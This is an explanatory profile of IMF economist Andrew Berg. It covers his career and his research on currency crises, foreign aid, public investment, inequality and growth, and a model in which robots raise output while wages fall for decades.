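# Andrew Berg: IMF economist who modeled robots, growth and inequality

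## Who is Andrew Berg, and what posts has he held?

Andrew Berg is a macroeconomist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organization of 191 countries that monitors its members' economies and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. He joined in 1993 and is a deputy director of its Institute for Capacity Development, the department that trains government officials. For most of his career he has written about currency crises, foreign aid, inequality, and monetary policy in poor countries.

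People who follow artificial intelligence tend to know Berg for one paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)*, which he published with Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna in 2018. In its model, robots raise output while wages fall for decades and inequality grows. Two more research articles followed, one in 2022 on whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries and one in 2025 on policy responses. In December 2023, Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri covered the subject for general readers in *Technology's Bifurcated Bite*, published in the IMF's magazine. Economists may well know him better for his work on other subjects. *Details about Andrew Gouinlock Berg*, his page in the online economics index EconPapers, lists 153 citations for the journal version of the robot paper, compared with 341 for a 2014 paper on redistribution and growth and 288 for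 a 1999 article on predicting currency crises, though the older papers have had more time to be cited.

### Harvard, Poland and the Treasury

Berg took a degree in applied mathematics at Harvard in 1986 and a doctorate in international economics at MIT in 1993. The years come from his American University faculty page, *Andrew Berg*, which also lists him as an adjunct lecturer in international affairs. Between the two degrees he worked with Jeffrey Sachs, then a Harvard economist, who advised governments on debt and later on the move from central planning to markets. In 1988 they published a paper on why some countries fell into the debt crisis of the 1980s and others escaped it.

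Berg was Sachs's associate in Poland from 1989 to 1991 and again in Russia in 1993. In January 1990 the Polish government freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened the country to foreign trade more or less at once, and output fell steeply before it recovered. In 1994 Berg published three pieces on the episode, one each on the stabilization of the economy, the mechanics of selling state firms, and whether the right macroeconomic policies had made companies restructure.

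He left the IMF twice for the US Treasury. In 1995–96 he was chief economist of its Mexico Task Force, while the Treasury and the IMF were lending Mexico billions of dollars after the peso's collapse had brought the country close to default. In 2000–01 he was deputy assistant secretary for East Asia and Latin America. In an October 2008 *Leader Profile* interview with Devex, a foreign aid news site, he described his Treasury work as "Mexico and the Asia crisis". The Asian crisis began in 1997, so his second stint probably dealt mainly with its aftermath.

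### Policy review and the African Department

Berg has worked on all three of the IMF's main jobs: surveillance, lending and capacity development. Surveillance means regularly reviewing every member's economy and policies, and capacity development means giving governments training and technical advice. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans.

American University's page describes Berg's early years at the Fund only as "a variety of positions". The first unit he names in the Devex interview is the Policy Development and Review Department, where he spent three years before moving to the African Department. The policy review staff write the rules that country teams apply and check that countries are treated much the same. The unit is now called the Strategy, Policy and Review Department. It was in the middle of two large reviews, one of surveillance and one of loan conditions, according to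 *IMF appoints Christian Mumssen as director of Strategy, Policy and Review Department* (2025), a report by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and the World Bank. Civil society groups argue that both surveillance and loan conditions make inequality worse.

Berg ran the Regional Studies Division in the IMF's African Department and was also the department's mission chief for Malawi. The department deals with individual countries. For example, the IMF's *Catriona Purfield* (2025) says that she, as a deputy director there, oversaw the loan programs and surveillance for Ghana, Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo, as well as a regular economic report on all of sub-Saharan Africa.

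Malawi is what the IMF calls a low-income country. Such a country is poor and usually depends on aid and on cheap loans from governments and international bodies, because private investors abroad will lend it little or nothing. A drop in aid or a jump in the price of imported fuel therefore hits it hard, since it can't borrow to get through a bad year as a richer country might.

A mission is a visit by an IMF team, and the mission chief leads the team and negotiates. Berg told Devex that he went to Malawi every few months for a couple of weeks, with four economists from Washington and two who lived in the country. The team collects the latest figures, checks whether the government has kept to the conditions of its loan, and tries to agree on policies for the months ahead. The IMF (2008) reported that on the visit of 10–20 March 2008, Berg's team met the finance minister, the governor of the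 central bank, donors, bankers, business people and villagers. The mission chief also explains the results to outsiders. A US embassy cable, Scoop's *IMF Gives Malawi Economy a Thumbs Up*, records Berg briefing foreign ambassadors in October 2007 on a review that Malawi had passed.

A mission chief makes recommendations to the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member countries and makes the decisions. In March 2008 Berg's team discussed a new three-year arrangement with Malawi's government. In September it returned for almost two weeks and, according to The Zimbabwean's *Malawi needs to strengthen public financial management* (2008), hoped for a new agreement by October. The Board's approval became public only on 3 December, and the arrangement was for one year rather than three. It provided US$77.1 million, of which the government could draw US$51.4 million at once, to help Malawi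 cope with the jump in fuel and fertilizer prices. The money came from a fund for countries hit by outside shocks, and the IMF (2008) noted that this was the first loan the Board had approved from it.

Berg might also spend a normal day at his desk, writing a note to Malawi's donors on what would happen if they did not increase aid, or a memo for the Board on the countries that rising food and fuel prices had hurt most. He gave the IMF some credit for Africa's faster growth since the mid-1990s, on the grounds that governments had brought down inflation and avoided excessive borrowing, often with the IMF's help. He was less happy with the paperwork, and thought people could put so much effort into internal process that they lost sight of giving good advice.

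He hoped to keep combining research with country work, but was "increasingly interested in stepping back" to build tools that IMF teams and the countries' own policymakers could use. He was already helping to make models of monetary policy for African officials, and two years earlier he had published a how-to guide to the method with Philippe Karam and Douglas Laxton.

### Models and calibration

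These tools are macroeconomic models, which are sets of equations that relate the broad quantities of an economy, such as output, wages, prices, investment and interest rates. Some of the equations are accounting rules, such as that this year's stock of machines equals last year's, minus what wore out, plus what firms bought. Others are assumptions about behavior, such as that households save a fixed share of their income. Given a starting point, the equations determine the values of these quantities in every later year. An economist can then change one thing, run the model again and compare the results.

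A small model for a central bank often has four equations, for the demand for goods, inflation, the exchange rate, and the interest rate that the bank sets in response to the other three. Many African central banks based policy on the quantity of money in circulation, but the models Berg described to Devex worked through interest rates. RePEc's *Andrew Gouinlock Berg*, another index of economists' publications, lists later applications to Zambia and Kenya.

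The equations alone give no numbers. Calibration is the step that supplies them: the economist chooses the model's constants from data or from other people's estimates, so that the model can run as a simulation. The standard textbook growth model is enough to show how this works. It has two equations:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

K(next year) = (1 − δ) · K + s · Y

Y is output, K is the stock of capital (buildings and machines), L is the fixed number of workers, and A is the level of technology. The constants are α, which governs how much capital matters in production; δ, the share of capital that wears out each year; and s, the share of income that people save and invest.

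If firms compete and pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, labor's share of national income in this model is 1 − α. So if workers receive 60 percent of income in the national accounts, the economist sets α to 0.4. Suppose other data suggest that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and 20 percent of output is saved. Capital stops growing when new investment just replaces what wears out, which happens when the capital stock equals four years of output (0.20 divided by 0.05).

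In the calibrated model, if technology improves by 10 percent, output immediately rises by 10 percent. People save part of the extra income, so the capital stock grows and output keeps rising for years until it settles about 17 percent above where it began. If the economist had set α to 0.3, the final gain would have been about 15 percent. Economists usually check a calibrated model this way, by changing a doubtful number and seeing how much the result changes.

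The alternative is estimation, which uses a statistical procedure to find the constants that best fit past data. Estimation requires long, reliable records, which low-income countries often lack and nobody has for a technology that is only now arriving. Calibration can be done without those records, but its results are "if–then" statements that apply to the real economy only as far as the equations and chosen numbers resemble it.

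In the textbook model, wages rise in step with output because the first equation fixes labor's share at 60 percent, whatever happens to technology. This matters for Berg's later work because an economist studying whether machines could take income away from workers has to start from a different equation.

### Research and training

Berg's next post, as chief of the Development Macroeconomics Division in the Research Department, brought him closer to the tool-building he had wanted. He held it at some point between the October 2008 interview and June 2017, by which time he was writing for the Institute for Capacity Development. The Research Department does analysis that other departments draw on, and its director is also the IMF's Economic Counsellor, in effect its chief economist. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas held both titles from 2022 until he returned to Berkeley in July 2026, according to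 Ada Derana's *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas to Step Down as IMF Economic Counsellor* (2026). Berg's division worked on the economies of poorer countries, and many of his papers from those years model what happens when such a country receives a surge of aid, borrows to build roads, or finds oil. Buffie and Zanna, who later wrote the robot paper with him, co-wrote several of them.

The IMF created the Institute for Capacity Development in 2012 by merging its old training institute into a department with a wider role, which includes raising money for training and technical advice. Berg is responsible for training officials from member countries and the IMF's own staff. According to *Capacity Development*, a chapter of the IMF's 2025 annual report, all members can use these services, but low-income and conflict-affected countries and those with IMF loans have priority. Much of the teaching happens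 at regional centers. The IMF reported in April 2026 that its center in China had delivered about 140 courses to more than 4,000 participants.

Berg described his institute's work in an article for the Joint Vienna Institute, or JVI (2017), one of these centers. His colleagues had redesigned the curriculum from scratch into nineteen courses. About 8,400 officials and nearly as many members of the public had completed an online course. The work closest to his own interests was smaller in scale. The institute was sending staff to work with particular central banks and ministries and train a few people in each to use models fitted to their own country.

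Berg acknowledged that attendance proves little and that skills are hard to measure. His best evidence was that about 95 percent of the agencies that sent people on courses agreed that the training had helped their staff do their jobs better. This is weak evidence because it is the opinion of employers who had chosen to send their staff. The tests that the institute had begun to give before and after each course should provide better evidence.

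He was still a deputy director in December 2025. The agenda of the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, held on 10–11 December, lists him with that title, as does *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), the IMF's April 2026 account of the event. He chaired a session with two papers, one on AI and competition between firms and the other on how unevenly AI's gains may fall across countries. Catriona Purfield, the former deputy head of the African Department, has been the institute's director since September 2025.

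### Whose views the papers carry

Most of Berg's papers first appeared as IMF working papers, which staff publish under their own names and which do not state IMF policy. His senior post makes it easy to mistake his research for the IMF's position, and newspapers often report staff research that way. His more popular work does not state IMF policy either. The page for *AI’s Real Risk to Wages* (Vaziri and Berg, 2023), an IMF podcast on AI and inequality, carried a notice that the views were the speakers' own and not necessarily those of the IMF or its Executive Board. Barhoumi and colleagues put a similar notice on their account of the AI workshop, even though the IMF had hosted the event and one of its deputy managing directors had opened it.

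The 2008 loan to Malawi was an IMF decision because the Board voted for it. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* is the work of three economists, one of whom, Buffie, is a university professor and not on the IMF's staff. The "yes" in its title is their answer rather than the IMF's. Academic referees reviewed the paper before the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published it in 2018, but referees judge whether an argument is sound and interesting, and have no say in what the IMF tells governments to do.

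## What did he study before robots?

### Predicting currency crises

In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's money, and either the exchange rate collapses or the central bank uses up its foreign reserves defending it. Thailand, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia all had one in 1997. Several teams of economists had recently published methods for predicting such crises. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Berg and Catherine Pattillo, then his colleague in the IMF's Research Department, tested whether three of those methods, used in late 1996, would have predicted the Asian crisis.

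The best known of the three was an early warning system by Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart. They took 15 monthly statistics, such as exports, reserves and bank deposits, and set a threshold for each based on the country's own history. For example, credit growth might count as a warning when it is in the top 20 percent of months on record. A low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses crises, so they chose the threshold with the fewest false signals relative to correct ones. Kaminsky later combined the signals, giving more weight to the more reliable statistics. She turned the total into a probability by checking how often a crisis had followed similar totals within 24 months.

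Some statistics predicted crises much better than others. When Berg and Pattillo reran the system on data up to April 1995, a crisis was 29 percentage points more likely than usual after a signal from an overvalued exchange rate, but slightly less likely after a signal from share prices.

Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose estimated the yearly risk of a currency crash from data on more than 100 developing countries. Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco tried to explain why Mexico's crisis of December 1994 spread to some countries but not to others. They blamed a combination of weak banks, overvalued currencies and low reserves.

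Berg and Pattillo re-estimated all three models using only what a forecaster could have known before the crisis, ranked countries by predicted risk, and compared the ranking with what happened in 1997. This is much harder than fitting a model to past crises, because there are few crises and many candidate statistics, and a researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that fits by luck. Tornell, for instance, made small changes to the third model after the Asian crisis and got good "predictions" of it, but other researchers found that his version did poorly on the crises of 1998.

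The Kaminsky system explained 28 percent of the variation in how badly 23 countries fared. The Frankel and Rose model explained 11 percent for a smaller group of countries, and the best version of the third model explained 5 percent, but neither of these last two results was distinguishable from chance.

A finance ministry could not have relied on even the Kaminsky system. If a predicted probability above 25 percent counts as an alarm, the system gave 83 alarms between May 1995 and December 1996, and a crisis followed within two years of 31 of them, or 37 percent. A crisis also followed 24 percent of the months without an alarm. The system ranked the Philippines and Brazil as the two countries most at risk for 1997, and Thailand, where the crisis began, sixteenth. Berg and Pattillo answered the question in their title with "yes, but not very well". They noted that credit rating agencies had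 not warned of the crisis either.

IMF staff began tracking several such models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reported that one long-range model had outperformed guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, but that two short-range private-sector models had generally done badly.

### Spending aid and absorbing it

Berg studied how poor countries use foreign aid. Aid usually arrives as foreign currency, so it both funds the government's budget and helps the country pay for imports. *The Macroeconomics of Scaling Up Aid* (2007), which Berg wrote with five colleagues, distinguishes between spending aid and absorbing it. A government spends aid when it runs a larger deficit, not counting the aid, than it otherwise would. An economy absorbs aid when it imports more, relative to what it exports, than it otherwise would. RePEc lists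 later papers in which Berg, Zanna and Rafael Portillo modeled how government spending and central bank reserves interact when aid arrives.

Suppose a donor gives a government $100 million to hire nurses. The government sells the dollars to the central bank for local currency and pays the nurses. If the central bank then sells the dollars to importers, the country gets $100 million of extra goods from abroad, which helps meet the extra demand. If the central bank keeps the dollars as reserves, the nurses have new money but there are no more goods to buy, so prices rise. The central bank can hold prices down by selling bonds to take the money out of circulation, but then interest rates rise and private firms invest less. Either way, the country's own people pay for the nurses, much as if the government had printed the money, while the aid stays in an account abroad.

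Central banks may keep the dollars because selling them strengthens the local currency, which hurts exporters, and because reserves are useful if the aid stops. But then the government also has to limit its spending, or the two policies work against each other. Absorbing aid without spending it does less harm. The government uses the money to pay off domestic debt, the central bank sells the dollars, and private firms get more credit and more imports.

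### Public investment and debt

A government that borrows to build roads pays for them years before they bring in much extra tax. In *Public Investment, Growth, and Debt Sustainability*, Buffie, Berg, Zanna and colleagues (2012) modeled a low-income country that sharply increases public investment. The model tracks how much the investment raises output, how much the government owes at home and abroad, how far it must adjust taxes and spending to keep the debt under control, and how the rest of the economy responds.

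A well-run program with high returns can eventually pay for itself, but the years before that may require steep tax increases. Commercial loans from abroad can spread those increases over a longer period, but the debt can keep growing if the government builds badly, raises taxes too slowly or has a run of bad luck. The risk is greater when the government tries to do most of the building at the start.

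In a 2015 paper, *Some Misconceptions about Public Investment Efficiency and Growth*, the same team and Andrea Presbitero questioned the common advice that wasteful governments should not invest more. Suppose two countries are similar except that one gets only half as much road for its money. If it always has, it also has about half as many roads, and in a standard model an extra mile is then worth about twice as much there. So an extra dollar of spending brings roughly the same gain in both countries. But a government does gain directly by becoming less wasteful.

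The 2012 model became one of the practical tools that Berg had told Devex he wanted to build. *Some Policy Lessons from Country Applications of the DIG and DIGNAR Models*, by Gurara, Melina and Zanna, reports that by 2019 IMF staff had applied it and a related model to countries more than 65 times in seven years.

The robot model shares two of its features. Capital builds up gradually, as in the textbook growth model, and the economy may take many years to reach its new level. People can therefore be worse off for a long time before they end up better off.

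### Growth spells and inequality

Berg's 1988 paper with Sachs found that more unequal countries tended to have worse debt crises. He returned to inequality twenty years later while studying why growth stops.

Income in developing countries often rises quickly for some years and then stalls or collapses, which a long-run average hides. In 2008 Berg, Jonathan Ostry and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, all IMF economists, began studying growth spells, which are sustained periods of rising income per person. Berg and Ostry used the same method in *Inequality and Unsustainable Growth* (2011). A statistical test finds years when a country's growth rate changed significantly and stayed changed for at least eight years. A spell starts with an upward change, after which income per person grows by an average of at least 2 percent a year, and ends with a downward change, after which growth averages less than 2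 percent. The eight-year minimum is meant to exclude brief commodity booms and recoveries from recessions.

The data covered 140 countries and contained 64 spells, only 20 of which had ended. Even very poor countries had often started one, but spells tended to last longer in rich countries and emerging Asia. Nearly all the spells there lasted at least ten years, compared with about two-thirds in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa.

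To look for reasons, Berg and Ostry borrowed a method from medicine. Medical researchers use a patient's age, weight and smoking habits to estimate the risk that the patient will die in the next year. Berg and Ostry likewise used a spell's length so far and the country's circumstances to estimate the risk that the spell would end. The method can also include spells that are still going on, just as a medical study can include patients who are still alive.

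They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households have the same income and 100 if one household has everything. These are the results when they considered six factors together:

| Change in the country | Increase in expected length of spell |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient falls from 40 to 37 | 50% |
| Trade goes from closed to open | 45% |
| Autocracy score falls from 1 to 0 on a ten-point scale | 25% |
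| Stock of foreign direct investment rises from 8% to 12% of GDP | 15% |
| Currency becomes 10 percentage points less overvalued | 8% |
| Foreign debt falls from 44% to 39% of GDP | 2% |

Inequality also held up better than the other factors when they changed the sample or the definition of a spell.

As a check, they looked at the history of particular countries. Colombia's spell ended in 1978, when a crackdown on drug cartels set off a long civil conflict. Its Gini was 53, against a sample average of 38, and the model estimated the risk of the spell ending at 66 times the average. This is limited support for the model, because Colombia's was one of only 11 completed spells in the main sample used to fit it. By the standard Berg and Pattillo set in 1999, a proper test would use spells that ended after the model was fitted.

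The April 2011 note cautiously referred to "associations rather than causation". In an article for the IMF's magazine that September, Berg and Ostry (2011) were more direct. They asked whether societies had to choose between efficiency and equality, and answered, "In a word, no." In *Inequality and the sustainability of growth*, Ostry and Berg (2013) called it "a big mistake" to analyze growth and income distribution separately.

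### Does redistribution slow growth?

Even if inequality harms growth, taxing the rich to help the poor might harm it more. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, because taxes and benefits weaken people's incentives to work and invest. Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides (2014), in *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth*, tried to separate the two effects. They measured redistribution as the difference between a country's Gini before and after taxes and cash benefits. Because few countries publish both figures, the three economists used a database by the political scientist Frederick Solt, who had estimated comparable figures for 153 countries from the available surveys.

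They first examined growth over five-year periods, using 828 observations. Each additional point on the Gini index, measured after taxes and benefits, was associated with growth about 0.14 percentage points a year slower. Growth was about half a percentage point a year slower at the 60th percentile of inequality than at the middle of the sample. The estimated direct effect of redistribution on growth was close to zero, but its estimated total effect was positive because redistribution also reduces inequality. The estimate of the total effect assumes that taxes and benefits do not change what people earn before tax.

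They then studied growth spells, this time counting only those that lasted at least five years. This gave 62 spells, 28 of them complete. Each extra Gini point raised by about 6 percent the risk that a spell would end in the following year, from 10 percent to 10.6 percent, for example. Redistribution made no clear difference until it exceeded about 13 Gini points. Beyond that, more of it seemed to shorten spells, but this effect disappeared when they allowed for economic shocks, institutions, debt and openness to trade.

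The journal version came out in 2018, with Yorbol Yakhshilikov as a fourth author, and reached the same main conclusions. It also included preliminary evidence on why inequality might matter. More unequal countries had less schooling, shorter lives and higher birth rates, all of which were associated with slower growth. But when the four economists went back to the 2011 note's eight-year minimum for spells, the link between inequality and the length of spells was generally no longer statistically significant, because there were fewer spells to study.

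Ostry, Prakash Loungani and Berg combined this research with other IMF work in the book *Confronting Inequality* (2019). They argue that inequality depends heavily on government policy, so countries can choose a more equal kind of growth.

### The objections

The most damaging criticism concerns the data. Many developing countries survey household incomes only once every five or ten years, and often measure what people spend rather than what they earn. Solt filled the gaps with estimates, sometimes drawing on other countries or other decades. In *Redistribution, inequality, and growth revisited*, Jäntti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020) found actual figures in another database for only 143 of the 828 observations. Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Redistribution in Malawi supposedly fell from 24 Gini points in 1980, which would have required a large welfare state, to 1 in 2005. In Bangladesh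 it supposedly rose from 0 to 23 in ten years.

When Jäntti and colleagues reran the growth analysis on the 143 observations, the effect of inequality was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. In the simplest version, the effect was nearly the same size, with each additional Gini point associated with growth 0.13 percentage points slower instead of 0.14. The estimate was less precise, as one would expect with a sixth of the observations. In two versions with more control variables, the effect also shrank considerably. Redistribution was associated with slower growth in two of the four versions, but they advised against making much of that. Their results leave open whether inequality slows growth, because there are too few reliable data to settle the question.

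Berg and his colleagues had anticipated much of this. IMF slides from 2015 described the data as "not perfect, but best available" and put the share of observations that used actual surveys at 88 percent. That figure probably counts any survey of incomes or spending, whereas Jäntti and colleagues needed figures from both before and after taxes. Ostry and colleagues had also repeated their growth analysis on a stricter sample of 462 observations, where the effect of inequality was larger. In 2018 the four economists ran the analysis 100 times with random errors added to the data, and the results held. This test addresses random errors, but it doesn't help much if some of the estimates are simply wrong. The finding on redistribution is less secure than the one on inequality because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers. Ostry and colleagues conceded that their data might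 contain too little information to reveal an effect in either direction.

The other objection is that correlation does not establish cause. Slow growth might increase inequality, or something else, such as bad government, might produce both. Ostry and colleagues dealt with the first possibility by using countries' past inequality, which later growth can't have caused. They tried to deal with the second by controlling for education, institutions and other factors. But no list of controls is complete, and they warned readers against drawing firm conclusions about causality.

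The answer also depends on whether one compares different countries or follows the same country over time. Kristin Forbes found in 2000 that when inequality rose within a country, growth tended to speed up over the next five years. In 2018, Berg and his co-authors also found a positive effect in their own data when they used only changes within countries. They argued that inequality changes so slowly that this approach discards most of the information. That is a reasonable defense of comparing countries with one another. But a government deciding on its taxes needs to know what will happen when one country changes, and the evidence for Berg's view comes mostly from comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

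## How does his robot model work, and what does it show?

Berg's research on inequality drew on countries' past records, which are little help in judging robots that nobody has built yet. To study robots, he returned to calibrated models and to Buffie and Zanna, with whom he had modeled aid and public investment. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2016) first described the robot model, without equations, in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*, an article in the IMF's magazine. They wrote that they were "mainly speculating" about where the technology would lead, but they still thought the case for government action was strong. Berg discussed the article in the IMF's *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2016), a podcast released on 31 August. According to the IMF's summary, he expected the robots' owners to make most of the money and do nearly all the consuming.

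The article first considered robots that could replace people almost perfectly, in which case wages never recovered, and then robots that were close but imperfect substitutes. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2017), a conference draft, made the imperfect case the benchmark and added two versions based on the arguments of more optimistic economists. The final paper came out in 2018, followed by a four-page response in the same journal, *Comment on "Should we fear the robot revolution?"* (2018), by Douglas Hanley, whom the three economists had thanked in their draft.

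### Two kinds of capital, and who saves

In the textbook growth model there is one kind of capital, and all of it makes workers more productive. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, split it in two. Traditional capital is buildings and conventional machinery. Robot capital is machines and software that can do people's work, including AI. Production has two stages:

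V = G(L, b · Z)

Q = F(K, V)

In the first stage, L workers and Z robots, each with productivity b, together supply work, V. In the second stage, that work combines with traditional capital, K, to produce output, Q. A warehouse needs shelves whether people or robots stack them, so more robots make the shelves more valuable.

Each stage has an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity between robots and workers is σ2. If σ2 is 2.5 and robot work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms use about 2.5 percent more robot work per hour of human work. The elasticity between traditional capital and work of either kind is σ1. The textbook model has a single elasticity of exactly 1, so labor's share of national income never changes.

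The other key assumption is that capitalists save and invest, while workers spend everything they earn. (In the versions with skilled workers, they save too.) Berg's old colleague Jeffrey Sachs had built robot models with different co-authors in 2012 and 2015, in which wage earners did the saving. When robots pushed wages down, saving and investment fell as well, and the whole economy could shrink. In Berg's model, robots raise the income of the people who invest, so the economy grows. Berg and colleagues defended their version by arguing that most ordinary American wage earners live paycheck to paycheck.

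In the model, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, so any harm to workers comes from lower pay rather than unemployment.

### Why wages fall first

Suppose robots suddenly become more productive. The economy has the same people, machines and buildings as the day before, but the robots get more done, so there is more work to combine with the same buildings. That lowers the value of an extra hour of work. On the other hand, people and robots are not identical, so more robot work makes the human contribution scarcer and more useful. The real wage, which is pay measured by what it can buy, falls at once if

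σ2 > σ1 / θK

where θK is the share of firms' costs that goes to traditional capital. A high σ2 means that robots compete closely with people. A low σ1 means that firms can't easily put extra work to use without extra buildings, and a high θK means that buildings matter a lot in production. All three make a fall in wages more likely.

Berg and colleagues set σ1 at 0.5 and θK at 0.35, so the threshold is 0.5 divided by 0.35, or about 1.43. The lowest σ2 in their main simulations was 2.5, well above that threshold.

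Investment then makes workers worse off for a while. Robots now earn a high return, so capitalists shift some investment to them from buildings and conventional machines, which leaves workers with more competition from robots and less equipment to work with. In the benchmark run, in which robot productivity rises by 200 percent and σ2 is 2.5, the stock of traditional capital shrinks by 4 percent in the first five years and does not pass its old level until year fourteen.

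Output still grows while wages are falling. Berg and colleagues wrote in the 2016 article that the owners of capital buy this output, at first mainly by investing and later by consuming more as well.

### Why wages recover

The robots need buildings to work in, so the return on traditional capital rises and draws more investment. Capitalists keep investing in both kinds of capital until the return falls back to 11 percent a year, which covers 5 percent for wear and tear and the 6 percent they require for waiting to consume. Human labor is the only input that hasn't grown, so it eventually becomes scarce enough for wages to rise.

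One can work out the final wage by hand. Firms in the model just break even. Once capital is back to its normal return, a unit of work must therefore cost what it did at the start. People originally accounted for 93.8 percent of that cost and robots for 6.2 percent. Robot work now costs a third as much. With σ2 at 2.5, the new wage, w, as a multiple of the old one, has to satisfy

0.938 · w^(−1.5) + 0.062 · 3^1.5 = 1

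This gives a w of about 1.24, so wages rise 24 percent. Output grows by a factor of w to the power of σ2, a 71 percent increase.

Because output grows so much more than pay, workers' share of national income falls from 61 to 44 percent. The real wage stays below its original level for 20 years, so a worker who was 45 when the robots improved would probably retire before it recovered.

This result depends mostly on traditional capital. When Berg and colleagues held it constant, output rose by only 21 percent and the wage ended up 11 percent lower. A model without traditional capital would therefore not show the recovery.

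They estimate that workers lose about 1 percent of consumption and capitalists gain about 24 percent, after weighing early losses against later gains and counting distant years for less. The extra income is easily enough to compensate workers, since fully offsetting their losses during the low-wage phase would take, on average, about a third of the increase in capitalists' net income.

### The economic singularity

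The recovery depends on people remaining at least slightly different from robots. If robots can replace them perfectly, so that σ2 is infinite, human labor never becomes scarce, because firms can always buy more robots instead. In an ordinary growth model, scarce labor eventually lowers the return on capital and stops growth. Without that scarcity, investment in each of the two kinds of capital keeps encouraging investment in the other, so growth continues indefinitely and the labor share falls toward zero. Berg and his co-authors call this an economic singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's better-known "technological singularity" involves machines that keep making themselves smarter, but this one requires only one small improvement in robots, as long as it makes them competitive with people.

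Wages can't keep up because an employer will never pay a person more than it costs to have robots do the same job, and better robots lower that cost. In the 2018 simulation, the real wage ends up permanently 13.4 percent lower, while capitalists' income grows without limit. Wages eventually recover if σ2 is 10 or 20 rather than infinite, though this may take more than a century.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a related result in a model where the amount of automation increases over time. Wages rise as long as capital accumulates fast enough relative to automation, and collapse if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

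### Three more hopeful versions

The economist David Autor argued in 2014 that commentators exaggerate how far machines replace people and overlook how they make people more productive. A robot that does part of a job can raise the value of the part that still needs a human. Berg and colleagues included this effect in their second model by dividing work into tasks that robots can do and tasks that only people can do. Workers can move freely between the two kinds of task, and everyone earns the same wage.

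This helps less than one might expect because displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks, which drives down pay there too. Wages would rise from the start only if traditional capital and workers in those tasks could replace each other much more easily than existing estimates suggest. With the same improvement in robots as before and σ2 again at 2.5, the low-wage phase lasts 27 years and the wage falls by as much as 5.3 percent. With σ2 at 5, the phase lasts 38 years and the wage falls by as much as 20.6 percent. In the long run, output rises by 45 percent and wages by 19 percent, both less than in the benchmark.

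The labor share falls from 61 percent to about 50, compared with 44 in the benchmark. (The paper gives 58 percent, but that doesn't fit its figures for wages and output.) Inequality therefore grows less in this version, but the economy also grows less.

In the third model, robots replace only low-skill labor, and skilled workers become more productive alongside them. "Low-skill" here means easily replaced by robots, whatever the worker's schooling, so it might include a bookkeeper with a degree but not a gifted carer without one. The results are much worse and gave the paper its alarming tone. When robot productivity quadruples, the low-skill wage falls by 26 to 56 percent, depending on the elasticities, while output rises by 30 to 105 percent. Low-skill workers' share of national income drops from 31 percent to between 8 and 18 percent. The 2016 article gave a similar figure, a 40 percent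 fall in the low-skill wage over "50 miserable years".

The break-even argument that guaranteed a recovery in the benchmark no longer guarantees one for low-skill workers. It implies only that the average of the two wages, weighted by their shares of cost, must eventually rise, which can happen even if low-skill wages fall, as long as skilled wages rise enough. Low-skill workers lose permanently only if σ2 exceeds a threshold, which lies between about 1 and 2.1 for the values of σ1 the authors thought likely.

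These losses also depend on the assumption that the number of skilled workers never changes, even after decades of their pay rising relative to everyone else's. Berg and colleagues note that college graduates' share of the hours worked by young American men stayed at about 40 percent between 1975 and 2015, although the wage premium for skill rose by 80 percent. That is decent evidence that supply responds slowly, but weaker evidence that nobody would retrain after a 50 percent pay cut, and the skills that matter in the model aren't the same as a degree. The second model has the opposite fault, since it assumes anyone can change jobs at no cost. Workers' actual ability to move into skilled jobs is presumably somewhere between these two assumptions, and how much low-skill workers lose depends heavily on where it is.

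The fourth model keeps the two types of worker and adds a sector where robots can't compete, such as home nursing, elementary teaching or psychotherapy. Autor had suggested in 2015 that as automation makes people richer, they will spend more on such services and create jobs there. Demand does rise in the model, but if the sector employs mostly low-skill workers, those laid off elsewhere move into it, and the extra supply keeps its prices and wages down. If it employs mostly skilled workers, prices rise but there are few jobs for the low-skill workers who need them. In the two runs the paper presents, low-skill workers do even worse for decades than in the third model, though slightly better in the very long run. Both groups gain in some cases, but these required small improvements in robots and raised wages by only a few percent.

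### New tasks

None of the four models allows for jobs that don't exist yet. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had focused on such jobs in a 2016 paper. In their model, technology advances both by automating old tasks and by creating new, more complex ones that only people can do. When automation makes labor cheap relative to capital, inventing new uses for labor becomes more profitable. Under certain conditions, automation and the creation of new tasks eventually proceed at the same speed, wages rise, and labor's share of income returns to where it started.

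Berg and colleagues called the paper ingenious but criticized its assumptions that robots are the only capital and that everyone saves. They also objected that the return to a stable labor share depends on an unusual assumption about how labor supply responds to wages. Their main criticism was that the results reveal little about the level of wages along the way, where most of the damage occurs in Berg's model.

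These are fair points about Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but they don't resolve the objection to Berg's. The benchmark run lasts for decades. In that time, new kinds of work could shorten the low-wage phase considerably, unless they come too slowly or robots learn them almost as soon as they appear. Berg and his co-authors assume no new tasks in their estimates of 20 years and more, but they could have added some to their model to see how many it would take to change the result.

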